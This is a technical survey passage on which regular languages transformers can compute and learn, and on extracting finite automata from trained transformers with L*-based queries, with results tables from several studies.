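Parity is outside every class in the table, but *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a soft-attention transformer that computes it. Like the counting heads described earlier, this transformer averages over the whole string. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the fraction of ones by only 1/n. A network that relies on this fraction needs more precision as strings get longer, so the fixed-precision theorems don't cover it.

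Training may not find a solution even when one exists. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through *sensitivity*, the number of symbols in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The sensitivity of "begins with 1" is 1, while that of Parity on 100 symbols is 100, the maximum, because every flip changes the answer. Each symbol in a long string contributes little to an average, so the network has to amplify that contribution greatly, which also amplifies small errors in its weights. The weights that compute Parity well on long strings therefore make up a tiny part of all possible settings, and small changes to them make the network compute it badly. This is compatible with the successes of Liu and colleagues on Parity at a fixed length of 100, since the difficulty grows with length.

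A different limit applies to tracking permutations of five objects, even if precision may grow slowly with string length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and precision that grows only logarithmically with string length, can solve only problems in TC⁰, which extends AC⁰ with majority-vote gates. David Barrington had earlier proved that composing a string of permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. If a transformer with these limits could track the permutations at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think they differ, but nobody has proved it.

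For the transformers in the table, the impossibility doesn't depend on this conjecture. Tracking permutations on strings that contain only one particular swap and a "do nothing" symbol is equivalent to computing Parity, so a network that can't compute Parity can't track permutations either.

### Small transformers, enormous automata

Even when a transformer has an exact automaton, the automaton may be far too large to write down. Take a language that contains a single string, in which a four-bit counter runs from zero to fifteen:

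0000#0001#0010# … #1111#

A hard-attention transformer can recognise this string without keeping a count. At each #, it collects the four bits before it, attends to the previous #, and checks that the number it has just collected is one higher. Other heads check that the string begins with 0000 and ends with 1111, and that every number has four bits. The string has 80 symbols, so its minimal automaton has 82 states, one for each correct prefix (including the empty one) and a dead state. With a 20-bit counter, the transformer needs only a few more comparisons per bit, but the automaton needs 22,020,098 states.

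*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) starts from a similar example and adds a second level of counting. The n-bit counter numbers the cells in a row, so a row has $2^n$ cells and can hold a $2^n$-bit number. The next row holds the next number. To check that number, each cell attends to the cell directly above, which is the most recent one with the same address, and to its neighbour in the row, which passes on the carry. The rows can then count through $2^{2^n}$ values, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6 and about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

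The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest string it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. An automaton that accepts at least one string must accept one shorter than its number of states, because a longer run would visit some state twice and the part in between could be removed. An equivalent automaton therefore has more than $2^{2^n}$ states. The transformer can be much smaller because the string itself contains the numbers and the network only has to compare them. An automaton can't reread earlier symbols, so it has to store the current row in its state.

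Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that the smallest equivalent automaton is at most doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent temporal-logic formula that is at most exponentially larger, and that formula has an equivalent automaton that is at most exponentially larger again. The target language therefore matters for extraction. An automaton with 22 million states describes the counter exactly but explains very little, whereas a short program with the rule "each number is one more than the last" is also exact and explains it well.

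Checking an extracted machine can be just as hard. Deciding whether two hard-attention transformers recognise the same language is EXPSPACE-complete, so any algorithm needs memory exponential in their size in the worst case. The same problem takes polynomial time for two deterministic automata.

These results don't show that trained transformers behave this way, because the counter networks are hand-built. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such compact solutions. They also leave open how compact fixed-precision softmax transformers can be. The automaton for the single-counter string never returns to a state it has left, so a softmax transformer of this kind can also recognise that string, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the network would have to be. For Parity or D4, where the correct automaton is small, an enormous extracted automaton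 would more likely reflect the network's errors or a poor extraction method.

### Machines that exist only because numbers are finite

Any transformer with a maximum context length can be trivially converted to an exact automaton by giving every possible prefix its own state. For binary strings of up to 100 symbols, this takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ states. The same construction works for any function on those strings, so knowing that an automaton exists doesn't help explain how the network computes its answers.

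Finite precision also makes recurrent networks finite-state, which is similarly uninformative. A network with D hidden numbers of k bits each has at most $2^{kD}$ states, because it has no other memory. A transformer's cache keeps growing, so finite precision alone doesn't bound its number of states. The proof by Henry and colleagues also relies on the arithmetic being unable to distinguish counts once they are large.

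Suppose a transformer decides whether a string has more ones than zeros. This language, Majority, isn't regular, because an automaton would need a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts. If rounding makes large differences indistinguishable, the network has a finite automaton, but the number format determines how many states it has. The automaton would describe where the arithmetic fails and obscure the network's simple comparison. A hard-attention transformer for $(01)^*$, by contrast, has a finite automaton even if its arithmetic is exact.

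Repeating the extraction with longer strings and higher precision is one way to tell the two cases apart. An ideal Parity network has two states however long the prefixes are. Majority has 21 states for prefixes of up to ten symbols and 201 for prefixes of up to 100, and the number keeps growing with prefix length. A Parity network that has only learned the answer for each count it saw in training would look like a two-state machine on strings of the training length, but not on longer ones.

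## What transformers learn when trained on regular languages

An extraction method can recover only what a network has learned. If a transformer trained on Parity has learned a different rule, an accurate method will return an automaton for that rule. It therefore helps to know how often transformers learn the right language, which researchers can measure from their outputs alone. They usually test for *length generalisation*, which is whether a network stays correct on strings longer than any in training.

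### Early comparisons with recurrent networks

In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal trained transformers with at most four layers on 18 regular languages. The task was next valid symbols, and every training string belonged to the language. For most languages, the training strings had up to 50 symbols and the longer test strings had up to 100. These limits were 100 and 200 for D2 and D4, and 500 and 600 for $(00)^*$. A test string counted as correct only if the network's answer was right at every position. The table gives the percentage of correct strings, averaged over the five best settings.

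| Language | No position encoding: training lengths | No position encoding: longer | With encoding: training lengths | With encoding: longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(01)^*$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No 000 anywhere | 24.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 92.4 |
| $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$ | 74.2 | 35.6 | 100 | 68.7 |
| D2 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 74.6 | 3.1 |
| D4 | 36.9 | 15.6 | 90.2 | 3.3 |
| $(00)^*$ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Parity | 22.0 | 0 | 68.7 | 0 |

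LSTMs scored 100 per cent on all 18 languages in both ranges. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that transformers generalise on star-free languages of *dot-depth* one but not on more complex languages. Later experiments on the same languages contradict this. Dot-depth measures how deeply a star-free definition must nest concatenations, and Dn has dot-depth n.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks of several kinds on 15 tasks, four of which a finite automaton can solve. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. Their transformers had no causal mask, so every position could attend to the whole string. Across ten runs and five position encodings, the transformers' best score on Parity was 52.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Their best scores were 61.9 on Cycle Navigation, which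 asks where a walker on a ring of five positions ends up after a series of moves, and 24.2 on simple arithmetic modulo five. Guessing gives 20 on both. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, scored 100 on all four tasks.

The transformers did well only on Even Pairs, scoring 96.4 per cent. This task asks whether the number of places where 0 and 1 are adjacent is even. That number is even exactly when the first and last symbols are equal, so the task doesn't require counting, even though it sounds like Parity.

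### Accept or reject

Unlike the two studies above, *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to accept or reject strings, as an automaton does. Its transformers were causally masked, with five layers and about 64,000 parameters. Each training set had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, about half of them in the language. In some runs, the network also had to predict the next symbol or the set of valid next symbols for strings in the language. The table gives percentage accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

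| Language | Transformer, up to 40 symbols | Transformer, up to 500, average | Transformer, up to 500, best | LSTM, up to 500, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with 1 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Even Pairs | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| $(01)^*$ | 100 | 72 | 86 | 100 |
| Two bracket types, depth at most three | 99 | 70 | 82 | 98 |
| Parity | 95 | 56 | 60 | 100 |

The averages are for the most successful training objective. The best runs come from a separate set of models tuned on strings of up to 80 symbols. Even with this tuning, the transformers did much worse than the LSTMs on the last three languages.

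### Programs that count

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion for when transformers will generalise to longer strings. The criterion uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Each line of a program computes either a yes/no value or a count at every position. A program can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that meet some condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. The paper's version also lets a program look back a fixed distance and use the position number modulo a fixed number. The program accepts a string if its last line gives "yes" at the end of the string.

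For D4, with 0 as the opening bracket, the following program is enough:

```
opens(i)  = number of 0s up to position i
closes(i) = number of 1s up to position i
bad(i)    = closes(i) > opens(i)  or  opens(i) > closes(i) + 4
errors(i) = number of bad positions up to i
accept(i) = errors(i) = 0  and  opens(i) = closes(i)
```

C-RASP programs can compare counts but can't take them modulo two, and Huang and colleagues prove that no such program recognises Parity. A C-RASP program can recognise $(00)^*$ because it can use the position number modulo two.

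They also prove that if a C-RASP program exists for a language, an idealised form of training guarantees length generalisation. For each length n, this training picks a transformer that is right on every string of up to n/2 symbols and has a complexity penalty close to the minimum. The penalty covers the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. A C-RASP program can be translated into a transformer-like network whose complexity doesn't grow with n, so the penalty stays bounded and only finitely many algorithms are possible. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length and is ruled out once the training strings are long enough to expose it. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is therefore right on every string of up to n symbols.

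Real training uses a sample of strings and gradient descent, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, a 2026 paper that calls C-RASP the standard formalism for such questions, also stresses that the learning model is idealised.

 

The theorem also gives no bound on how long the training strings have to be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a later proof that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general.

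Huang and colleagues tested this in practice on 17 of the regular languages from the 2020 experiments. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 languages with programs, but not for the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found a similar pattern with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Whatever the random seed, accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell as strings got longer for the others.

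### Local patterns

Transformers do best when one or two symbols at known places decide the answer, as in "begins with 1" and Even Pairs. On $(01)^*$ they scored 100 per cent in the 2020 experiments and averaged 72 per cent in those of Butoi and colleagues, but the tasks differed. The 2020 network predicted the next symbol and saw only valid strings, so it never had to detect 00 or 11. It also trained on all 25 valid strings with 2 to 50 symbols. Butoi and colleagues tested recognisers, which have to find a single doubled symbol anywhere in a string of up to 500 symbols.

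The language $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$ contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. It is star-free and its automaton has only two states, yet it has no C-RASP program, and transformers fail to generalise on it. The lookup head described earlier can find the relevant symbol, but only if its attention scores grow with the length of the string. If the scores stay fixed, a long enough run of 2s outweighs that symbol. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes transformers' persistent errors on flip-flop tasks, where the network has to recall the last value written, to the language's lack of a C-RASP program.

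### Bounded brackets

The 2020 transformers almost never got longer D2 or D4 strings entirely right, but Huang and colleagues' transformers generalised on the bounded Dyck languages in their set. Two details of the set-up probably explain much of the difference.

Without a start symbol or position encodings, a transformer computes the same vector at every position of 000, because it only averages identical vectors. It therefore can't distinguish 0 from 00, although in D2 another bracket may open after 0 but not after 00. Huang and colleagues put a start symbol before every string, so a head that attends equally to all positions gives that symbol a weight of 1/2 after one 0 and 1/3 after two.

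Huang and colleagues also trained the position encodings that longer test strings would use. A network trained only on positions 1 to 100 has never used the encoding for position 150, so they placed each training string at a random offset. A 50-symbol string, for example, might occupy positions 91 to 140.

Transformers do not always learn a language well, even when a C-RASP program exists for it. The two-bracket language of Butoi and colleagues has such a program, which can count the opening and closing brackets of each type separately at each depth. But their transformers averaged 70 per cent on strings of up to 500 symbols.

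### Counting modulo a number

In all these studies, transformers trained on Parity don't generalise to longer strings. They can do well within the training lengths, as Liu and colleagues' models did at 100 symbols, but Butoi and colleagues' models averaged only 56 per cent on strings of up to 500, barely better than guessing.

On $(00)^*$, the outcome depends on the position encoding, as it does in theory. When Bhattamishra and colleagues used a fixed encoding that alternates between two values, a transformer without residual connections scored 100 per cent on strings of the training lengths and on longer ones. The same encoding gave 0 per cent on $(0000)^*$, which needs a period of four. With trainable encodings, the network learned a similar alternating pattern, but only up to the length of the longest training string. Random offsets also remove this obstacle, and the transformers that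 Huang and colleagues trained with them generalised on $(00)^*$.

Whether a language is star-free is therefore a poor predictor of whether a trained transformer will generalise on it. Transformers can generalise on $(00)^*$, which isn't star-free, and fail on the star-free language $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$.

### Labels, negative strings and scores

The amount of feedback per string also changes the results. With one accept-or-reject label per string, the Parity transformer that Butoi and colleagues selected scored 60 per cent on new strings of up to 40 symbols. Adding a second objective, predicting the valid next symbols, raised the score to 95 per cent. In Parity both symbols are always valid, so the only new information is whether the string could end at each position, which amounts to labelling every prefix as odd or even. The extra labels hardly helped on strings of up to 500 symbols, where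 the average rose from 53 to 56 per cent. Across all their languages, no additional objective helped consistently.

Training a recogniser also requires strings outside the language, and random ones are often too easy to reject. Delétang and colleagues avoided accept-or-reject training because there is no general way to construct a sufficient set of negative examples. Butoi and colleagues drew half of their proposed negatives at random and made the other half by editing strings from the language, usually in only a few places. On $(01)^*$ and the two-bracket language, the transformer performed worst on strings one or two edits away from a string in the language.

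Even so, a high score doesn't always mean that a network has learned the language. In the paper's version of Cycle Navigation, each string lists a series of moves and then a final position, and the network must reject the string if that position is wrong. The best transformer, simple recurrent network and LSTM all scored 93 per cent. All three had trouble with correctly formatted strings that gave the wrong final position, so a network could probably reach this score by checking only the format, without tracking the moves.

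Some of the disagreement is only about how to report results. A network that is right at 98 per cent of positions, with independent errors, will get only about 5 per cent of 150-symbol strings right at every position. The 3.3 per cent on D4 in the 2020 experiments could therefore come from a network that is right at nearly every position.

Researchers also differ in whether they report the best run or the average. Delétang and colleagues' best LSTM scored 100 per cent on Even Pairs, while Butoi and colleagues' LSTMs averaged 83. Butoi and colleagues' best LSTM also reached 100, although they present the gap between 100 and 83 as a contrast between the studies. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) is stricter, counting a task as solved at size n only if a single trained model exceeds 90 per cent normalised accuracy at every test size up to n.

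### A high score on the wrong language

Suppose a network is meant to recognise $(01)^*$ but accepts any string that begins and ends with 0101. The test strings all have 20 symbols. Half are copies of the one correct string, and the other half are random incorrect strings. Only about one in 256 of the incorrect strings begins and ends with 0101, so the network scores 99.8 per cent.

The network's score drops to 70 per cent when the random strings are replaced with copies of the correct string with one randomly chosen symbol flipped. The network detects the flip only in the first four or last four positions, where it falls 40 per cent of the time. An exact extraction from this network would give an automaton with ten states instead of three. Someone who trusted the score on random strings might blame the extraction method for the seven extra states.

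Something similar happened with the real networks that Butoi and colleagues trained on $(01)^*$. Two of their transformers, trained with different additional objectives, classified every validation string of up to 40 symbols correctly. But they had learned different rules, and on strings of up to 500 symbols, one scored 83 per cent and the other 55.

Longer test strings revealed the difference in this case, but two networks could agree on every string of up to 500 symbols and differ on a string of 501. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly claim their networks generalise to arbitrary lengths without extracting and analysing the automata those networks implement.

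## Learning an automaton by querying the transformer

Some extraction methods feed the network chosen strings, record its outputs, and build an automaton that produces the same outputs. These methods are based on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language.

### How L\* finds the three states of $(01)^*$

L\* needs a *teacher* that answers two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a given string is in the language. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a *counterexample*, a string the automaton misclassifies. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) describes this as a two-player game in which the learner tries to ask as few questions as possible.

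L\* records the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry shows whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. For $(01)^*$, the table starts with ε as both prefix and suffix, and the entry is "yes". L\* then queries the one-symbol extensions, 0 and 1, and gets "no" for both. The existing state has the answer "yes", so L\* makes 0 the representative of a second state and queries its extensions too.

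| Prefix | Followed by ε |
|---|---|
| ε | yes |
| 0 | no |
| 1 | no |
| 00 | no |
| 01 | yes |

The first two rows represent the states, and the other three give the transitions. The row for 1 is the same as the row for 0, so both symbols lead from the start to the second state. From there, a 0 keeps the automaton in that state and a 1 leads back to the start.

This two-state machine is wrong because it accepts 11 and 001 as well as 01. Suppose the teacher returns 11 as the counterexample. In the machine, the prefixes 0 and 1 lead to the same state, but appending 1 to each gives 01, which is in the language, and 11, which isn't. L\* therefore adds the suffix 1 as a column to distinguish the two prefixes.

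| Prefix | Followed by ε | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no | start |
| 0 | no | yes | after a 0 |
| 1 | no | no | dead |
| 00 | no | no | dead |
| 01 | yes | no | start |
| 10 | no | no | dead |
| 11 | no | no | dead |

The row for 1 now differs from the rows for ε and 0, so it becomes a third state, and L\* adds rows for its extensions, 10 and 11. Every extension matches one of the three states, and the teacher confirms that the automaton is correct. The two columns are the tests that sorted the prefixes of $(01)^*$ at the beginning, and L\* found them from the answers on eleven different strings.

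Two prefixes with different rows belong to different Myhill-Nerode classes, because the continuation in at least one column distinguishes them. In the version that *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes, the learner keeps exactly one representative of each class it can distinguish so far, so its machine never has more states than the minimal automaton. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so a language whose minimal automaton has n states takes at most n proposals, provided the teacher never makes a mistake.

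The method also works for Moore machines if the table entries are output labels. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) apply this variant to transformers in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, the first version of their paper on Moore machines. Richer labels can reduce the number of queries. For example, labels that list the next valid symbols separate all three states of $(01)^*$, so L\* finds them from the first column and needs no counterexample, although it still needs longer suffixes for D4.

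### Equivalence queries on a network

A membership query takes a single forward pass of the trained network. Equivalence queries are much harder. The complexity results above showed that comparing two languages can take exponential memory, even for idealised hard-attention transformers. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* adds that a trained network's language may not be regular, even when the network generalises well. In that case, no finite automaton is correct and L\* can keep adding states forever.

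The simplest substitute is to test the proposed automaton on random strings. If 1,000 of them show no disagreement, we can be 95 per cent confident that the automaton and the network disagree on less than 0.3 per cent of strings drawn in the same way. This bound is of little use for $(01)^*$, because an automaton that rejects everything is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20, and 1,000 random strings would almost certainly not include it.

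In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) encountered this with balanced parentheses mixed with letters. They trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, and limited each extraction to 400 seconds. Every automaton that L\* proposed handled parentheses up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Extraction reached depth two for the GRU and three for the LSTM when random strings were the test, and depth eight for both with the search described next.

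### Searching with a partition of the activations

Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton proposed by L\* with a second, rougher one whose states are regions of the network's hidden vectors. They search both automata in parallel for a conflict, starting with the shortest strings. When they find one, they use the network's output to determine which automaton is wrong.

Suppose L\* has proposed the correct automaton for $(01)^*$, but the vectors for the prefixes 0 and 1 fall in the same region. The region then corresponds to "after a 0" for one prefix and to "dead" for the other. The suffix 1 separates those two states in the proposed automaton, which accepts 01 and rejects 11. The region gives both strings the same answer, so at least one of the two automata must be wrong, and the next step is to run the network on both strings. If it accepts 01 and rejects 11, the proposal was right about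 both and the region has to be split. If it accepts both, the proposal was wrong about 11, and L\* gets 11 as a counterexample.

After the first split, the method splits a region by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. Each of these splits adds one region. The first split instead cuts the space along each of the d dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which can create $2^d$ regions. Weiss and colleagues used d = 10. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. The larger first split and the starting strings are meant to keep the search from ending too early with a tiny automaton. If time runs out before the two automata agree, the method returns the last automaton L\* produced.

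Every counterexample found this way is a string on which the network disagrees with the proposed automaton, so each state in the extracted automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. However, the search can still accept an automaton that doesn't match the network, because the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network. This happened in one LSTM experiment, where the search accepted a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

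On recurrent networks, the method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small binary languages, in under two seconds each. It learned the exact target language for 36 of 54 larger, randomly generated automata.

Extraction failed on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The LSTM classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search soon found that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. L\* later proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. A large extracted automaton can therefore be a sign that the network has learned something complicated without being a usable description of it.

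### A one-layer transformer in place of the recurrent network

Adriaensen and Maene change little in this method. They partition the transformer's prefix representations, taken just before the output layer, instead of a recurrent network's hidden vectors. These representations have 16 dimensions, and layer normalisation gives them all the same length, so they differ only in direction.

A transformer's next vector can't be computed from just its current vector and the next symbol, so the search has to store the prefix that produced each vector and run the network on that prefix plus one more symbol. Two prefixes can also have the same final-layer vector but different ones after the same next symbol, and no partition of that layer's vectors could separate those prefixes.

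This could make the search miss counterexamples or stall. It can't produce false counterexamples, because each candidate is still checked against the network. The states of the learned automaton still come from L\*'s table of answers.

The transformers have one layer, four attention heads, an MLP of width 64 and rotary position encodings, which make attention scores depend on the distance between positions. A start symbol precedes each string. Adriaensen and Maene trained three networks per language on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of about 100 and about 1,000 symbols. They kept the weights that did best on validation strings of 100 symbols, so they were already selecting for performance on strings longer than those in training. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

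*Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers* reports F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. These run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false positives and misses. The paper computes agreement in the same way, with the extracted machine's labels in place of the correct ones, so agreement is close to the share of matching answers but not exactly equal to it.

### Networks that have never seen an invalid string

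The first experiment follows the 2020 study by Bhattamishra and colleagues. The networks predict the next valid symbols and train only on strings in the language. The last three columns give the agreement between the extracted machine and the transformer on random strings.

| Language | States in correct machine | States extracted | 10 symbols | 100 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
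| Only 1s | 2 | 1 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Begins with 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $(01)^*$ | 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| D2 | 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 0.823 | 0.712 | 0.762 |
| $(00)^*$ | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.785 |
| $(000)^*$ | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Parity | 2 | 2, timed out, 2 | 0.999 | 0.928 | 0.891 |

The first four languages have a dead state, and the extracted machines lack it. For $(01)^*$, all three networks gave this machine:

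| State | Label (0, 1, end) | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 101 | after a 0 | start |
| after a 0 | 010 | after a 0 | start |

A symbol that should lead to the dead state leaves the machine in its current state. After 00, for example, the network still predicts that a 1 can come next. It behaves like Liu and colleagues' walker on a line with two cells, with 0 as "right" and 1 as "left", so its state depends only on the last symbol. The training data doesn't contradict this behavior, because every prefix of a valid string alternates. Yang, Svete and colleagues describe the same possibility in theory, with a next-symbol predictor that generates exactly $(01)^*$ and has no dead state.

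D2 shows why counting states is not enough. The main text says that two of the three D2 runs were exceptions to the missing-state pattern, but the table and the appendix both show only one. That run produced the correct number of states, four, but the fourth duplicates an existing state, and the dead state is still missing.

The usual measure of success, *sequence accuracy*, does not capture any of this. Under this measure, a network accepts a string if it marked each symbol as valid before reading it and marks the end as valid at the last position. On 0010, the network for $(01)^*$ marks the second 0 as invalid, so the string counts as rejected whatever the network predicts afterwards. On random strings of about 100 symbols, these networks had a sequence accuracy of 1.000. Their F1 score over all positions was only 0.045, because nearly every position in a random string comes after the first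 invalid symbol, where the correct label is 000. The two-state machine had an agreement score of 1.000 with them, so it describes them far better than the correct automaton does.

The perfect scores on $(01)^*$ in the 2020 experiments are compatible with the same two-state rule.

$(00)^*$, $(000)^*$ and Parity have no dead state, meaning that any prefix can be completed to a string in the language. Valid training strings therefore contain every kind of prefix. For these languages, every extraction that finished gave the correct machine. But the agreement figures for Parity are misleadingly high. Both symbols are always valid, so always answering "everything is valid" scores 0.933 against the correct labels. The transformers scored slightly lower, with 0.928 at 100 symbols and 0.892 at 1,000.

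### Networks trained to name the state

In the second experiment, the networks train on random strings and predict the state at every position, which removes the ambiguity about invalid strings. Adriaensen and Maene add the two-cell and three-cell walkers. The fourth column shows how well always predicting the most common state would match the correct labels at 100 symbols. The last three columns again give the agreement between the machine and the transformer.

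| Language | Correct states | Extracted states | Constant answer | 10 symbols | 100 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Begins with 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.330 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| Walker, two cells | 2 | 2 | 0.341 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Walker, three cells | 3 | 3 | 0.174 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| $(01)^*$ | 3 | 3 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
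| D2 | 4 | timed out, timed out, 4 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $(00)^*$ | 2 | 2 | 0.339 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| $(000)^*$ | 3 | 3 | 0.170 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |
| Parity | 2 | 2, timed out, 2 | 0.340 | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.551 |

For Parity, two of the three extractions gave the correct two-state machine. But the networks themselves averaged only 0.802 on their training strings and 0.591 on strings of 100 symbols, where random guessing would give about 0.5. The correct machine therefore doesn't match the behavior of the network it was extracted from.

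This can happen because the search looks at short strings first and stops when the regions it has reached are consistent with L\*'s proposal. For a two-state machine, that takes very few prefixes, and the networks were nearly always right on strings of up to ten symbols. The extracted machine therefore describes what the network does with short strings and doesn't show that the network has learned Parity.

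The row for $(00)^*$ shows the same thing more clearly, because those networks were perfect on the training strings and all three extractions succeeded. At length 100 the networks scored 0.638, close to the score of about 0.66 expected from a network that was right at the first 32 positions and guessed at the other 68.

Random strings are a weak test of agreement on $(01)^*$. This language has what looks like the best result in the table, with the correct machine in every run and full agreement at every length. But random strings reach the dead state after two symbols on average, so answering "dead" every time scores 0.970 at 100 symbols and 0.997 at 1,000. The two other states matter only on the prefixes 0, 01, 010, 0101 and so on, which are rare in a random test set.

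Adriaensen and Maene looked at those prefixes separately, in the network that generalised best. Its final-layer vectors pointed in the right directions for about ten symbols, but on longer alternating prefixes they turned towards the direction for "dead". The extracted automaton accepts 0101…01 at any length, whereas the transformer labels it dead once it grows beyond a fairly short length. Agreement on random strings was still 1.000, so that test did not reveal the difference.

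The training data probably explain the failure. A random string alternates correctly for its first n symbols with probability $2^{-n}$. Of 10,000 training strings, about ten do so for ten symbols, and about one for 13. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that a similar imbalance in the training data caused the failure on D2, where the network stopped tracking 0101… correctly from position 13, well within the training length.

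For $(01)^*$, networks trained only on valid strings never learn the dead state, while those trained on random strings learn it well but lose the two live states after about ten symbols. Training on a mixture of valid strings and strings with a single error, as Butoi and colleagues did in part, is one way to address both problems.

### What one attention layer can pick out

Adriaensen and Maene also ask why some languages were learned so much better than others. Their answer uses *reset sequences*, strings that lead to the same state from every starting state. For the walker with two cells, every single symbol is a reset sequence, because a 0 always leaves the walker on the right and a 1 on the left. For "only 1s", a single 0 always leads to the dead state. "Begins with 1" has no reset sequences, but the first symbol alone determines whether a string is accepted.

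Adriaensen and Maene propose that a one-layer transformer generalises when a fixed number of symbols determine the state. These symbols can be the most recent ones, occur anywhere in the string, or be at a known position. The attention patterns fit this idea. In the network for "begins with 1", one head attended almost entirely to the first symbol. In the network for "only 1s", heads attended strongly to zeros. With three cells, separate heads attended to the current symbol and to each of the two before it. These patterns come from one short string, 010101. Adriaensen and Maene say that testing the hypothesis will require interventions on the networks.

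The hypothesis also predicts where the networks should fail. Suppose a head's score for the decisive symbol is higher by s than its score for each of n other symbols. The decisive symbol then gets the weight

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n}.$$

With s = 3, this is about half when n = 20 and about 9 per cent when n = 200, the same dilution as on $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$.

Adriaensen and Maene tested this on a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. The network for "only 1s" tracked the state correctly until position 54, then behaved as if the 0 had never occurred. The network for "begins with 1" failed on the same string from position 132. Random strings would hardly ever have revealed the first failure, because about half their symbols are zeros. The networks for "only 1s" had perfect scores at 1,000 symbols.

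The walker with three cells fails for a related reason. The sequences 00 and 11 fix its position, but an alternating string contains neither, so the position depends on how the walk began. The walker ends in cell 0 after 010101 but in cell 1 after 0010101, which adds only a 0 at the start. The influence of that 0 on the transformer shrinks as the string grows, and the transformer confused the two cells before position 40.

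Adriaensen and Maene present the walker as evidence that one layer can be enough where Liu and colleagues' construction used two. That holds for most random strings of moderate length, but the alternating string shows that the network had not learned the walker's rule for all strings. These limits apply to one-layer networks in particular. The deeper networks that Huang and colleagues trained with random position offsets did generalise on bounded Dyck languages.

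### Extraction without looking inside

The activations serve only to find counterexamples, and Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) did without them in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They used L\* and a related algorithm called KV, and replaced equivalence queries with test strings. This method won TAYSIR, a 2023 competition on extracting simpler models from trained networks. Garat, Iturbide and colleagues also used active learning in their entry.

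One of the networks was a BERT-type transformer with one block, six heads and 12-dimensional vectors. The organisers, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), reported in *TAYSIR Competition* that it had an accuracy of 1.0 on a language with 64 symbols. Muškardin and colleagues extracted an automaton with two states from it. The transformer had no causal mask and computed its answer at a special symbol in front of the string, so one pass over a string did not produce a separate representation of each prefix to partition. L\* could still query each prefix as a separate string.

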